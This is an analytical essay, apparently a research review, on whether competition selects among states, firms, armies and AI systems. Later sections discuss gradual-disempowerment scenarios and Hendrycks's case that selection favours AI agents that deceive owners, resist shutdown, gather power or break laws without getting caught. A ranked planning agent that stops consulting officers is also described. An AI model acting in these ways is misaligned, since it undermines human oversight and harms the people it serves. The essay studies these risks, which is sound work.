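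Earlier studies had disagreed. Keith Otterbein compared 42 societies and found that centralised ones were more likely to kill women and children. Ember and colleagues found that states in eastern Africa committed more atrocities than other societies in internal wars, but were not significantly more likely to kill people indiscriminately in external wars. Basava could have missed a modest effect, because the study covered only 73 societies and they varied widely. A comparison across societies also cannot show whether the crueller ones lasted longer.

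The cases in Basava's review suggest that whether a society spares people depends more on its aims than on its strength. Conquerors who want taxpayers or slaves have a reason to keep people alive, while those who want empty land may drive them out or kill them. Governments that feel insecure may turn to mass killing. Stateless societies can also show restraint, as the Mae Enga of New Guinea did when they fought deadly clan wars but had rules protecting women, children and the wounded. Cruelty could still spread if it happened to accompany a successful way of fighting, but these cases do not show that it usually did.

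### Capacity, size, cooperation and aggressiveness

The link with war is clearest for state capacity, a government's ability to tax and administer its territory. Latin America is a hard test because scholars have often described its wars as too rare and mild to build states. The political scientist Luis Schenoni argues in *Beyond Colonialism* (Cambridge University Press, 2025) that capacity there grew in the nineteenth century, when countries fought one another, and stalled in the twentieth. But defeated states seldom disappeared. Paraguay, for example, survived a catastrophic defeat by Brazil, Argentina and Uruguay in 1870. War may therefore have built capacity mostly by pressing governments to reform and copy one another, and less by eliminating weak states.

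The growth in size is just as clear over thousands of years, but its cause is less certain. Currie and colleagues report that societies have more often become larger and more complex than the reverse, although shrinkage and collapse were also common. Large states did not become dominant by lasting a long time. According to Works in Progress' *The entrepreneurial state*, European states with at least one city lasted less than a century on average between 800 and 1850. Farming, trade and inheritance may each explain part of the trend. The decline of conquest since 1945 has removed one of the main ways war could continue it.

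The best evidence on cooperation comes from small societies, where Handley and Mathew found a link between Kenyan herders' raiding norms and whom they would help. Norms about punishment and family life had no significant effect. One would expect this difference if competition between groups had shaped the norms of war, though the researchers had not predicted it.

War may not be needed to explain cooperative institutions in large states. *Social complexity promotes cooperation and functional integration in large-scale societies* (Sandeford, Turchin and colleagues, 2026) argues that intensive farming crowds people together until they deal with too many others to know them all, so formal rules have to replace personal knowledge. It predicts that complexity grows with the one-sixth power of population, so a society with ten times as many people should be about 1.5 times as complex. Data on hundreds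 of past societies support this prediction. Competition is one of the constraints in the model, but a society could also adopt formal rules simply because it had grown.

Aggressiveness has the weakest support. The 2013 simulation cannot test it, because every state has the same chance of starting a war whenever its border squares get a turn. In Europe, Cederman and colleagues found that states that had spent at least a quarter of their time at war since 1490 were much larger than more peaceful ones, and that the gap widened over the next three centuries. But their count includes states that were defending themselves, and size could also have led to war, since a large state has more neighbours to fight and more land that others want.

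To show that war selected for aggression, researchers would have to record which state started each war, whether its successors or imitators also started wars, and whether they outlasted more cautious states. Johnson and colleagues reported that many attackers since 1500 failed, which gives some reason to doubt that war selected for aggression. A successful conqueror may need an efficient treasury and a disciplined army more than an unusual eagerness for war.

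## Do companies and armed forces meet the conditions for selection, and does AI change that?

Competition can select among today's companies and armed forces only if they meet Lewontin's three conditions of variation, differential fitness and heredity.

Companies differ from one another, and so do armies. Even within one industry, some companies stay much more efficient than others, according to *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen. They also survive at different rates, but survival is a crude test of any particular habit. Branwen imagines a business whose managers make millions of decisions, with no feedback except whether it goes bankrupt. If it does, the cause might be the wrong accountant, too little research or a distant war. Good decisions should still be more common among survivors if enough companies try different things,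 but learning this way is slow and expensive. Armies get even less feedback because, as Sharman argued, wars are rare.

### Do organisations inherit anything?

Heredity is harder to establish. In *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), the economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter located it in routines, the regular ways in which a firm makes things, hires people and decides what to research. Employees often know how to follow a routine without being able to write it down, and newcomers learn it from them, so the routine can outlast everyone who started it. A firm with profitable routines expands, and more of the industry then works the way it does, even if no new firm has appeared. When profits fall, a firm in their models looks for better routines, including those of its rivals.

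The sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman doubted that established organisations can change much. In articles from 1977 and 1984, they argued that industries change mainly because new organisations replace old ones. An old organisation has money tied up in equipment, departments that defend their budgets, and customers who expect it to behave as before. Hannan and Freeman thought that selection favours this rigidity because customers and backers prefer reliable organisations, and reliability requires doing things the same way each time. An organisation that rebuilds its core gives up this advantage and takes on some of the risks of a newcomer.

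Edith Penrose attacked Alchian's argument in 1952 and rejected the whole comparison with biology. As Levallois explains in *Why were biological analogies in economics “a bad thing”?*, she held that an analogy can explain something only if the two processes have enough in common. She argued that firms grow because people in them decide to pursue profits, and that calling their innovations "mutations" doesn't explain them. When Alchian denied that his theory depended on biology, she quoted his original claim that it embodied "the principle of biological evolution and natural selection".

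Penrose also worried that such comparisons give business an "aura of naturalness" and distract people from ethics and public policy. She quoted a Rockefeller who had called the growth of a large business "merely a survival of the fittest" and compared it to a prize rose, grown by sacrificing the buds around it. Levallois adds that Penrose became more sympathetic to evolutionary economics late in life.

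Penrose is right about planning, but her point doesn't rule out selection, because Godfrey-Smith argues that selection can act on designed differences too. Planning weakens selection when managers can change their organisation's habits faster than competition rewards or punishes those habits. Penrose's objection therefore matters more or less depending on whether Hannan and Freeman are right about how rigid organisations are. Their theory fits restaurants or software firms, which open and close often, better than the armies of modern states, which seldom disappear.

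Branwen has a different reason for doubting that companies have heredity. He argues that they vary and undergo selection but can't replicate. A division that a company spins off may lack whatever made the parent successful. If companies copied themselves as well as bacteria do, the descendants of one superb firm from 50 years ago might now run every industry. Fast-food chains are a partial exception, since they use a manual to open thousands of similar outlets, but they copy only the outlet and not the head office that designed it.

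Single practices spread more easily than whole companies, but they may not have the same effects everywhere. Currie and colleagues note that some governments borrowed rules from other countries during the Covid-19 pandemic, and that how well a rule worked seemed to depend on each country's laws, attitudes and geography. In the earlier example of 100 organisations, a 10% advantage vanished if one in eleven successors failed to inherit the aggressive habit, and many human organisations probably copy less reliably than that.

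### Bad methods without bad intentions

Imperfect heredity can still be enough for selection to do harm. Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The Natural Selection of Bad Science*, simulated 100 laboratories that compete by publishing. Each laboratory has a certain "power", its chance of detecting an effect that really exists. It also puts in a certain "effort", from 1 to 100, to avoid false alarms. Careful work takes longer, so at each step a laboratory starts a study with probability 1 − 0.2 × log₁₀(effort). One new hypothesis in ten is true. A false one still gives a positive result with probability

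power / (1 + (1 − power) × effort)

Journals accept every positive result about a new hypothesis and no negative ones. With power fixed at 0.8, these rules give the following averages for 1,000 steps:

| Effort | Studies started | True findings published | False findings published |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 625 | 50 | 28 |
| 15 | 765 | 61 | 138 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 80 | 600 |

The most careless laboratory publishes almost nine times as much as the careful one. It even makes more true discoveries, but readers can't tell them from the 600 false ones.

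After each step, the simulation picks ten laboratories at random and closes the oldest. It then picks another ten, and the one that has earned the most credit from publishing founds a new laboratory that uses the same methods, occasionally with small changes. No laboratory cheats or changes its methods after it opens.

All the laboratories began with an effort of 75. When effort could change from one generation to the next, it fell almost to the minimum, and by then most published findings were false. When power could change instead, it rose until every study gave a positive result, whether or not the hypothesis was true.

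Repeating other laboratories' experiments did not solve the problem. In Smaldino and McElreath's model, a laboratory whose finding failed to replicate lost 100 times what it had gained from that finding. Effort still collapsed, though more slowly, even when half of all studies were replications. With enough replication, careful laboratories did better on average, but the top performers, which founded most of the new laboratories, were careless ones that nobody had caught. Bold states had a similar advantage in the simulation by Johnson and colleagues, because although many perished, a few grew very large.

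Smaldino and McElreath collected 44 reviews of published studies in the social and behavioural sciences from 1960 to 2011. On average, a study had only a 24% chance of detecting a small effect, and this did not improve over the period, despite repeated warnings. Selection could explain the lack of progress, but so could researchers knowingly running quick studies to help their careers. Smaldino and McElreath suspect a mixture, and accept that the evidence cannot separate the two. Their simulation does show that when people choose to reward publications, poor methods can spread without anyone choosing them.

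### Copying a whole company

Software removes one obstacle to heredity, because a copy of a program is exact. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) bases a forecast on this in *What fully automated firms will look like*, an essay written with help from Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. He imagines companies in which AI systems do all the work, including management. In his forecast, Google could replace its 30,000 middle managers with copies of one AI chief executive. A company could also copy an entire team that had worked well together and put the copies to work on a thousand projects. Patel expects competition to select among such firms at unprecedented speed, though he is only "25% sure" that his description is roughly right.

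Branwen had suggested something similar in *Gwern*, a 2024 interview with Patel. He expected companies to copy whole departments, each with an AI programmer, manager, secretary, lawyer and finance officer. The companies could make random changes to each copy and keep the version that performed best. This would preserve good teamwork even if nobody understood why a group worked well.

In the same interview, Branwen expected companies led by a person to beat companies run entirely by AI, because he thought AI systems would be too short-sighted to plan strategy. If he was right, competition would favour firms that kept a human in charge of their goals.

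Even an exact copy of a company's software also does not reproduce the whole company. A copy of an insurer's software, for example, comes without the insurer's licence, customers or reputation. Patel himself expects data and intellectual property to become more valuable once labour is easy to copy. He writes that General Motors can hire Tesla's engineers but cannot get Tesla's self-driving model or the driving records behind it. AI may therefore make copying much more accurate within a company while leaving its methods as hard for rivals to imitate as before.

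Patel also asks why there would still be many companies. Firms exist partly because organising work internally can be cheaper than buying it from outsiders, and AI could make organising it internally much cheaper. The most efficient firm might then expand into everything. He thinks this is not inevitable, because a very large firm's internal plans can lose touch with what customers want. If a few firms did absorb the rest, selection would have fewer companies to act on.

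### How far automation has gone

*The AI-Only Firm of the Future* (2025), by the consultancy BCG, describes a hypothetical insurer that has no staff, charges half as much as its rivals and settles claims in minutes. BCG did not know whether such firms were five or 15 years away.

The US armed forces have orders to automate faster. In a memorandum of 9 January, Pete Hegseth, head of the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense), ordered the department to become an "AI-first" fighting force (Department of War, 2026). One of the first seven projects is a network of AI agents to help with everything from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes. Hegseth wanted new commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release. He also set up a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law, and he listed testing and certification among the areas where officials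 should remove obstacles.

The memorandum is good evidence of deliberate choice under pressure. Hegseth described military AI as a race and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where imperfect alignment means that AI systems do not behave as people intend. He acknowledged this danger and chose to accept it, without any army first having to lose a war.

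An army that has been ordered to automate may not have done so. In *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, Elise Annett and James Giordano report that Emil Michael, the department's head of research, thought it had historically used AI too little. They expect the new policy to change who makes decisions, and mention plans to run commercial models such as Grok on classified networks.

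Use was already spreading quickly when Hegseth gave the order. According to GovCIO Media & Research's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*, an official said that more than 800,000 people had used GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform, since its launch in December. That is over a quarter of the department's three million personnel. But the figure counts a person who edited one letter with it the same as a person who planned an operation with it, so it doesn't measure how many decisions the software makes.

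Updating models more often does not necessarily speed up selection. If each round of competition took 30 days, the 31 rounds in the earlier example would take about two and a half years. But when a supplier replaces a model, all the organisations that use it can change without any of them failing or copying a rival. A habit that came from the old model then persists only if the new one has it too or staff recreate it through their instructions. Frequent replacement can therefore break heredity, even though each copy of a model is perfect.

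Easy replacement also weakens Hannan and Freeman's argument that change comes mainly from new organisations because existing ones are rigid. The Department of War told its programme managers to buy systems with parts that other companies can replace. If an army can replace its planning software in a month, it has less of that rigidity.

### Too few competitors

When only a few organisations compete, luck can matter more than any advantage. The Moran process, a standard model from population genetics, shows how much. The number of organisations stays fixed. At each step one of them leaves a copy, and one picked at random disappears to make room. Suppose a single organisation in a population of *N* has a new way of behaving that makes it *r* times as likely as each of the others to leave a copy. The chance that its behaviour eventually takes over the whole population is

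(1 − 1/*r*) / (1 − 1/*r*^*N*)

If the new behaviour makes no difference, the outcome is pure luck and the chance is 1/*N*. The table compares this case with one where the newcomer has a 10% advantage (*r* = 1.1) and one where every rival has a 10% advantage over the newcomer.

| Number of organisations | With the advantage | By luck alone | With the handicap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 24% | 20% | 16% |
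| 20 | 11% | 5% | 1.7% |
| 200 | 9% | 0.5% | Almost zero |

Among 5 organisations, the better behaviour is only slightly more likely to take over than a useless one, and a harmful one takes over about one time in six. Among 200, the better behaviour is 18 times as likely to take over as a useless one, but it still fails 91% of the time when only one organisation starts with it. Selection therefore works best when many organisations try the same thing. In this model, the 5 aggressive organisations out of 100 in the earlier example would die out 62% of the time.

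A large advantage can make up for a small population. If the new behaviour doubled the chance of leaving a copy, it would take over a population of 5 about 52% of the time. So the objection is serious for small advantages among great powers or the few companies that build the most capable AI models, but much weaker for insurers or retailers, which are numerous. However, a large population can behave like a small one if nearly all its members copy the same two or three leaders.

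### Many customers, few models

Organisations that rent the same AI model may also vary too little for selection to have much effect. Suppose that half the variance in how much risk companies take comes from their AI models and half from their own rules, and that the two are unrelated. If all the companies switch to one model, the first half disappears. If a company's growth rises in proportion to the risk it takes, the covariance term in the Price equation also halves. Competition is as fierce as before, but it changes the average level of risk half as fast.

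A shared model can also create a trend that looks like selection. If a supplier releases a more aggressive version, all its customers may become more aggressive within weeks. If the change began on the release date, the supplier's training is a more likely cause than selection.

Organisations that share a model still differ, because they give it different instructions, data and tools. They also still have some choice of supplier. But large customers can make suppliers more alike. Hegseth directed the Department of War to require "any lawful use" terms in its AI contracts and to treat "model objectivity" as a main criterion when buying. Companies that want the department's business have a reason to meet the same terms, which could reduce the differences between their models.

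### Selection inside the organisation

Both objections are weaker if selection acts on things inside organisations. A country has one army, but that army may use thousands of AI agents, sets of instructions and tactics. Staff can copy these exactly, change them easily without replacing the underlying model, and see the results within days. Patel imagines a company that gives its most successful departments more money and computing power, so that their way of working spreads.

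The Department of War has ordered something close to this. One of its seven projects, Swarm Forge, is a competition to discover, test and scale up new ways of fighting with and against AI. Hegseth also wanted the department to rely mainly on measures of usage and "mission impact" when deciding which AI tools to give more money and which to drop. Officials rank a wider group of AI projects by speed and impact and report on them every month.

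What spreads under such a system depends on what officials measure. Suppose one version of a planning agent stops to ask an officer when the evidence is unclear, while another carries on. The second finishes sooner, so it rises in a ranking based on speed, and other units adopt it. Caution declines because it is correlated with slowness, although nobody asked for less of it. Effort declined in a similar way in Smaldino and McElreath's simulated laboratories. Measuring mission impact could prevent the decline in caution, but only if the second agent's mistakes come to light. If officers understand the trade-off and prefer the faster agent anyway, they have chosen the result deliberately.

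Selection inside the organisation therefore deals with the problem of small numbers and much of the problem of shared models. But agents then spread by doing well on the organisation's own measures, which may have little to do with whether the organisation can beat its rivals. In the earlier example of two companies, managers who put their own power first became more common through promotion even though they were bad for business.

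Competition between organisations can eventually correct a bad measure. Branwen says companies plan and learn through a fast internal process that can go wrong, and that bankruptcy acts as a slow external check on it. A company that rewards the wrong agents should lose money, and its owners may find out within a few years. An army's external check is war, so in a long peace its internal rankings could favour the wrong agents through hundreds of rounds of selection before an enemy exposed the mistake.

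## Could institutions leave human purposes behind while every AI obeys?

Some AI safety researchers worry that competition among the owners of AI systems could lead to a world few of those owners want, even if every system does what its owner asks. Retraining the models would not help, because they would already be working as intended. By contrast, an army whose rankings reward the wrong agents has made a mistake that its commanders would want to correct.

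### Companies that stop needing customers

AI researcher Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) describes processes that persist whichever people or machines carry out each step. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one walker, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It hardly matters who is in front. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped Critch with the idea, explains that roles such as producer and consumer, and the overall structure of a market, account for these processes better than the conduct of particular firms does.

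Critch's main story begins with software that recommends better business decisions. Managers find that it can do almost all of their work, and firms that don't automate fall behind their competitors, so nearly every firm automates. Automated firms in construction, materials and utilities start trading mainly with one another because they close deals faster. Once they have robot factories, they need nothing from anyone else. The firms replace bank money with digital currencies, which leaves regulators without records of their transactions. Consumers get plenty of cheap goods, which makes it hard to prove harm in court. By the time people realise that the firms no longer serve them, they depend on the firms too much to stop them. The factories go on to use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

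Critch retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers do, and again with countries relaxing their rules to attract the automated firms, but the ending stays the same. He compares competitive pressure to a control loop, because a firm that automates too slowly loses business to faster competitors.

Critch also tells two versions of a story in which two countries build systems to detect an attack, and each threatens to annihilate any attacker. In one version the machines retaliate by themselves, and in the other officers have orders to retaliate when the system reports an attack. In both versions, a malfunction kills everyone. More reliable sensors would make this less likely, but he argues that the mutual threats are also a cause.

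The retellings illustrate his claim but don't test it, because he chose how each would end. They also mix deliberate choices made under pressure with the elimination of firms that refuse to automate.

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, objected that the firms in the story do not really obey their owners. An automated chief executive that served its shareholders would warn the board where things were heading. If food and oxygen ran short, it would work as hard to secure them as it had worked to build factories. The story partly supports him, because Critch describes the firms' true objectives as opaque networks of parameters, tuned to produce profitable habits.

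Critch replied that a board can give up control by issuing an order. In his example, an automated chief executive at first checks its decisions with the board. These meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the chief executive to manage without them. The chief executive warns that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely, and the board accepts this. Every board would prefer all the companies to slow down, but none wants its own company to do so alone.

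Small mismatches could then add up. If there is a 99.99% chance that the board would approve of any one decision, the chance that it would approve of all of the first 10,000 is 37%, and for a million decisions it is practically zero. Most of the mismatches might be harmless, and a board could reverse a serious one if it noticed in time. So the danger in Critch's revised story comes from the boards' failure to agree on a slower pace.

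### An economy and a culture without people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend the argument to the economy, culture and the state. They think these systems serve people tolerably well for two reasons. People deliberately steer them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The systems also need human labour and thought to function, so they cannot neglect people entirely. Kulveit and colleagues suspect we underrate this dependence because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

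In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and labour's share of national output stayed at around 60% for over a century. Firms make what people want largely because people earn wages to spend. If AI systems take over the work and governments do not redistribute the proceeds on an unprecedented scale, firms will serve whoever has the money instead.

People could lose control of the economy while getting richer. Suppose people control half of it and AI systems run the other half for other purposes. If the human half grows by 3% a year and the AI half by 10%, after 50 years people are more than four times as rich but control less than 4% of the economy. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until some people cannot afford necessities.

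The argument about culture relies on cultural group selection. Ideas have always needed human minds to spread, and societies that adopted ruinous beliefs tended to lose out to others, which limited the damage. AI systems can write, recommend and repeat ideas themselves, so a harmful idea might keep spreading even if the people who held it did badly.

An early example is Sydney, a volatile and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing Chat in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers reported them, and the text entered the training data of later models. Models from other companies, such as Llama 3.1, can now adopt the character after a few lines of prompting. This is good evidence that a pattern can pass between models through public text, but weaker evidence that culture can develop without people, because Sydney spread only after people found it interesting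 enough to share.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that many attempts to use one system to restrain another only move the problem. If a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, citizens come to depend on a state that no longer depends on them. If the government polices AI-made culture, it gains power over what citizens believe. Giving citizens more direct control over the state would make it more vulnerable to whoever shapes their opinions. Companies can also use their profits to influence both politics and culture, as the tobacco industry did for decades.

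These links are plausible, but Kulveit and colleagues do not measure them. Influence can also run the other way, as when governments eventually restricted tobacco. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of their scenario and a similar one, points out that such accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI. A slow transition would give voters and governments more chances to interrupt it.

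### Soldiers, taxpayers and oil

War once gave rulers a reason to bargain with their subjects. Kulveit and colleagues, citing Tilly, argue that governments became more responsive because they needed people's taxes and military service. A state that needed skilled workers and willing soldiers had reason to provide schools and extend political rights. Its soldiers and police could also refuse orders. If machines do the fighting and produce the wealth, a state might win wars without its people's consent.

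Schmookler thought that competition protected people's welfare only while their welfare contributed to power, and automation could end that contribution. Suppose two states each produce 100 units, and one spends 20 of them on its people. While soldiers and workers are human, this spending may strengthen the state enough to make up for the 20 units. Once machines replace them, the spending no longer adds to the state's power. The other state can spend 100 units on weapons against its rival's 80, an advantage of 25%. In International Studies Quarterly (2024), Morgan MacInnes and colleagues wrote that under competition "what is effective becomes mandatory". They argued that technologies that seem beneficial can harm people by making unequal states more competitive.

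Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues (2018), in *The Martial Origins of Democracy*, tested the historical bargain by comparing records of conscription and voting rights since the Napoleonic Wars. If governments give conscripts the vote in return for their service, extensions of the vote should go to men and come mainly during wars, when service is most dangerous. If rulers instead act out of fear of the armed men they have gathered, other democratic reforms should follow too, especially just after a war, when the troops come home.

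The researchers studied 1,371 country-years (one country in one year) in which some men still lacked the vote. In that sample, the vote was extended to men of more social classes 47 times. Conscription made an extension more likely, but only in wartime. Conscription had no discernible effect on votes for women, was not related to other democratic reforms, and did not tend to protect democracies from coups. These results fit the idea that governments traded votes for military service better than the idea that they feared an armed population.

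The bargain therefore seems to have been real but narrow, though the evidence is only 47 extensions. The study also doesn't show that people lose the vote once an army stops needing them. Britain and the United States ended conscription decades ago without narrowing the franchise, and women in most countries won the vote without ever facing conscription. But all these states still needed their people's work and taxes, so their history doesn't show what would happen in a state that needed neither.

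Fear of revolt may still have mattered in some cases. Aidt and Franck found some evidence that the Swing riots in the English countryside in 1830 and 1831 influenced the Great Reform Act of 1832, which gave more men the vote. If unrest won such rights, automated police and surveillance would endanger them more than automated armies would.

States that live on oil revenue come closer to the imagined future, because they can pay their armies and elites without taxing the population much. Kulveit and colleagues treat them as a warning but offer no data. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo tracked countries over time in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) and found that growing reliance on oil and minerals did not generally make governments more authoritarian. Norway was a democracy when it struck oil and has remained one, so the institutions a country has before the money arrives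 may matter a great deal. But even the richest oil state needs people to staff its police and army. If AI removed that need too, the danger would be greater than the history of oil states suggests.

### Can humane institutions copy what works?

The state that spent 20 units on its people could instead put everything into weapons now, as its rival does, and look after its people once it is safe. Christiano set out the general idea in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The name comes from game theory, where a player can sometimes avoid a disadvantage by adopting the opponent's strategy. Applied to the future, the assumption is that selection would act on actors' strategies but not on their aims. Actors with humane aims would have no built-in disadvantage, because they could use any strategy that works and then use the resources they gain for different purposes.

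In the talk *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) separates work from the values that direct it. For example, parents who hire a guard to protect their children don't have to be good at fighting themselves. Carlsmith expects that human workers will eventually be hopelessly uncompetitive with AI, but human values could still prosper if AI systems did the work on people's behalf.

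Carl Shulman, who studies the long-term future, estimated how little a civilisation might lose by keeping its values. He imagined two civilisations spreading through space, one that wants to create happy lives and another that wants only to expand. The first can expand at nearly full speed and start creating happy lives when there is nothing left to claim. Until then it only has to carry some extra instructions, which might slow it by one part in a trillion. Over 10 billion light-years, it would fall behind by a hundredth of a light-year. With an advantage that small, the 5 aggressive organisations in the earlier example of 100 would need almost three trillion rounds to become half the population.

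Living people, however, cannot postpone eating until the competition is over. This matters less the richer the state is. If AI raises its output from 100 units to 10,000 and its people still need 20, the share they need falls from 20% to 0.2%. Suppose that organisations multiply in proportion to what they have left after feeding their people, and that 5 in 100 spend nothing on people. Those that spend nothing would grow to half of all organisations in about 13 rounds at the lower output, but would take nearly 1,500 rounds at the higher one.

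Critch agrees that supporting people would take very few resources in the long run. He worries that ruthless organisations could win in the early years, while the burden is still heavy.

### Where copying fails

Christiano listed exceptions. He thought the most important was that people might be unable to make AI systems pursue their aims. Relying on AI would then be a good strategy only for those who did not mind what it pursued. In his exchange with Critch, he also conceded that competition could do harm where property is insecure, or where a bloc that reinvests nearly everything goes to war with one that spends more on its people.

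Carlsmith adds cases in which the AI systems obey perfectly and humane actors are still at a disadvantage. Humane actors may refuse to lie or steal, they have fragile human bodies to protect, and they may stop to ask whether a plan is right while a rival acts.

Caring about what happens after a defeat can also be a weakness, as Wei Dai shows with a game in *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn’t work even for consequentialists*. Player A values its own victory at 3, B's victory at 2 and the ruin of both at 0. B values its own victory at 3 and everything else at 0. A moves first and can attack, surrender or wait. An attack has a 60% chance of victory and a 40% chance of ruining both sides. If A waits, B gets the same three options, and if both wait, each has a 50% chance of winning.

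If its turn comes, B will attack, because 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 is better than 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. A can foresee this, so its options are worth:

- attack: 0.6 × 3 = 1.8
- wait, and let B attack: 0.6 × 2 = 1.2
- surrender: 2

A therefore surrenders. It could copy B and attack, but by its own values it would do worse. A would attack if it valued B's victory at less than 1.8. Still, the game gives one reason selection could favour institutions that care little about mutual destruction. Their rivals give way, even when both sides have equally good weapons and equally obedient AI.

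Carlsmith thinks people often confuse such handicaps with races that leave everyone worse off. Two states in an arms race would both prefer smaller arsenals, so both have a reason to agree to limits. An actor that values growth for its own sake, which he calls a "locust", has no such reason, because it likes building weapons. It may also move faster by burning resources that anyone else would want to keep.

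Like Schmookler, he suspects that competition gradually favours actors that value power for its own sake, which would change ends as well as means. But he concedes that he is free to pick whichever rival would beat humane actors. Even if such a rival is possible, competition among AI systems may not produce one.

### Property, votes and bargains

People whose work nobody needs might still live on their shares in automated companies. Carlsmith describes a common vision in which everyone has an AI assistant that earns money for them. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that ownership would be enough, and cite Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, who began the Industrial Revolution with most of the advantages and lost power to entrepreneurs. The aristocrats did not become destitute, however, because the law still protected what they owned. People living on shares would therefore depend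 on the state continuing to enforce their property rights when it no longer needs them.

Voting gives people influence that does not depend on being useful. A majority could tax automated companies and limit what AI systems may own. Kulveit and colleagues fear that elections would continue while AI systems drafted the laws and explained them to politicians, leaving voters with less and less to decide. But if the systems obeyed, citizens could ask their own AI advisers to explain a bill and argue against it. The greater danger is that a government with automated police could ignore the result of an election.

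AI could also help competitors reach agreements. The boards in Critch's story would all prefer to slow down, so they have something to gain from a deal. One of his critics argued that owners of obedient AI systems could ask them to work out how to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues suggest AI delegates that could faithfully represent people in negotiations too fast for humans to follow. But Critch thinks companies and countries will probably fail to agree unless research on bargaining makes significant progress, and he points to competition law as an obstacle to agreements between companies.

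Bargaining would not restrain an actor that wanted growth for its own sake. Carlsmith concludes that the best futures probably require some limits on competition, such as a ban on creating such actors. This also frightens him, because an authority able to enforce those limits could become a tyranny or end experiment and learning. He compares such an authority to Cronus, the Greek god who ate his children so that none could overthrow him.

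Kulveit and colleagues add that if one country limits AI and others do not, it may lose economic power to them. If people have leverage because their governments need them, they are in the best position to demand such limits, and firm guarantees of their property and votes, while those governments still rely on them for taxes, work and military service.

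## Would competition breed selfish AI or tame AI?

Competition may harm people even when every machine obeys its owner, and disobedient machines would make that harm worse. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the research organisation Center for AI Safety, argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that competition would produce such machines. He expects companies and armed forces to adopt whichever AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) best help them beat their rivals. He thinks those agents will tend to deceive people, gather power and follow only weak moral rules.

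### Why Hendrycks expects selfish AI

Hendrycks thinks natural selection may come to dominate AI development, because competition weakens the safety measures that people would otherwise use to shape it. He also thinks natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. If he is right about both, the most influential agents will probably be selfish. Some developers may build altruistic agents, but less altruistic ones will outcompete them.

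Hendrycks thinks AI agents meet Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. They vary because companies, armies and private users want different things from them. They resemble their predecessors because developers adapt old systems, and even a model trained from scratch reuses earlier data and designs. Some spread faster than others because people prefer them. Web browsers changed in a similar way when users abandoned Microsoft's Internet Explorer for rivals such as Google's Chrome, and Microsoft then built its next browser on the same underlying technology as Chrome. That took decades, but Hendrycks thinks millions of generations of AI could pass within one human lifetime.

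In his sense, behaviour is selfish if it spreads an agent's own information at the expense of others, whatever the agent intends. A male lion often kills another male's cubs, which makes their mother more willing to mate with him, but he doesn't need to know anything about heredity to do this. By the same standard, an AI that takes over a task and leaves a person jobless is often selfish. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, also calls AIs selfish if they help people develop successors that are more intelligent but harder to understand.

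This broad definition makes Hendrycks's conclusion easier to support but less alarming. Accounting software that firms buy because it replaces clerks would count as selfish, although it does what its buyers want. A catastrophe would require something worse, such as agents that deceive their owners or resist being switched off.

Hendrycks gives reasons to expect those traits too. An AI that only appears useful may sell as well as one that is useful. An AI that is essential to a company's daily work is more likely to survive than one that is easy to switch off. An agent that gains money and influence can do more for its owner, so more people will want it.

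He also expects agents with looser rules to do better. One company may tell its agent not to break the law, while another tells its agent "don't get caught breaking the law". The second agent has all the options of the first, plus some illegal ones. Whether those are profitable depends on enforcement. Suppose a law-abiding agent earns 100 in each round, and breaking the law adds 5 but carries a 10% chance of a fine of 30. The fine costs 3 on average, so a lawbreaker earns 102 on average. If agents spread in proportion to their earnings, lawbreakers would grow from 5% of the population to half in about 149 rounds. If the authorities caught twice as many, the fine would cost 6 on average, lawbreakers would earn 99, and their share of the population would shrink.

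Hendrycks cites the history of AI as evidence that competition already erodes safety. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed rules that engineers could inspect. Later systems taught themselves, performed far better and were much harder to understand. This shows that developers will give up transparency for performance. It is weaker evidence that competition selects for selfish traits, because developers gave up transparency knowingly.

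### Breeding instead of blind selection

The economist Tyler Cowen complained in Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023) that Hendrycks had reached an extreme conclusion by verbal argument alone, when biology and economics have many formal models. Cowen wanted a model that included two ideas. The first is that people will copy and recommend the AIs that please them, at least initially, and few employers look for ruthless assistants. The second is that people can reward AIs for good work, as employers do with staff, and stop investing in AIs that shirk. Researchers have since built mathematical models of the problem and let AI agents compete in a simulated market.

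In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich develop a similar objection from the philosophy of biology. They accept that AI development may meet Lewontin's conditions, but say these are only a minimum. In a 2009 book, Godfrey-Smith described a scale from less to more Darwinian processes. A population's position depends partly on how accurately its members are copied and how much their success comes from their own features rather than luck. Empires are a marginal case because they grow and shrink without clearly reproducing. AI may be marginal too, since developers borrow ideas from rival lineages and sometimes replace a whole design at once.

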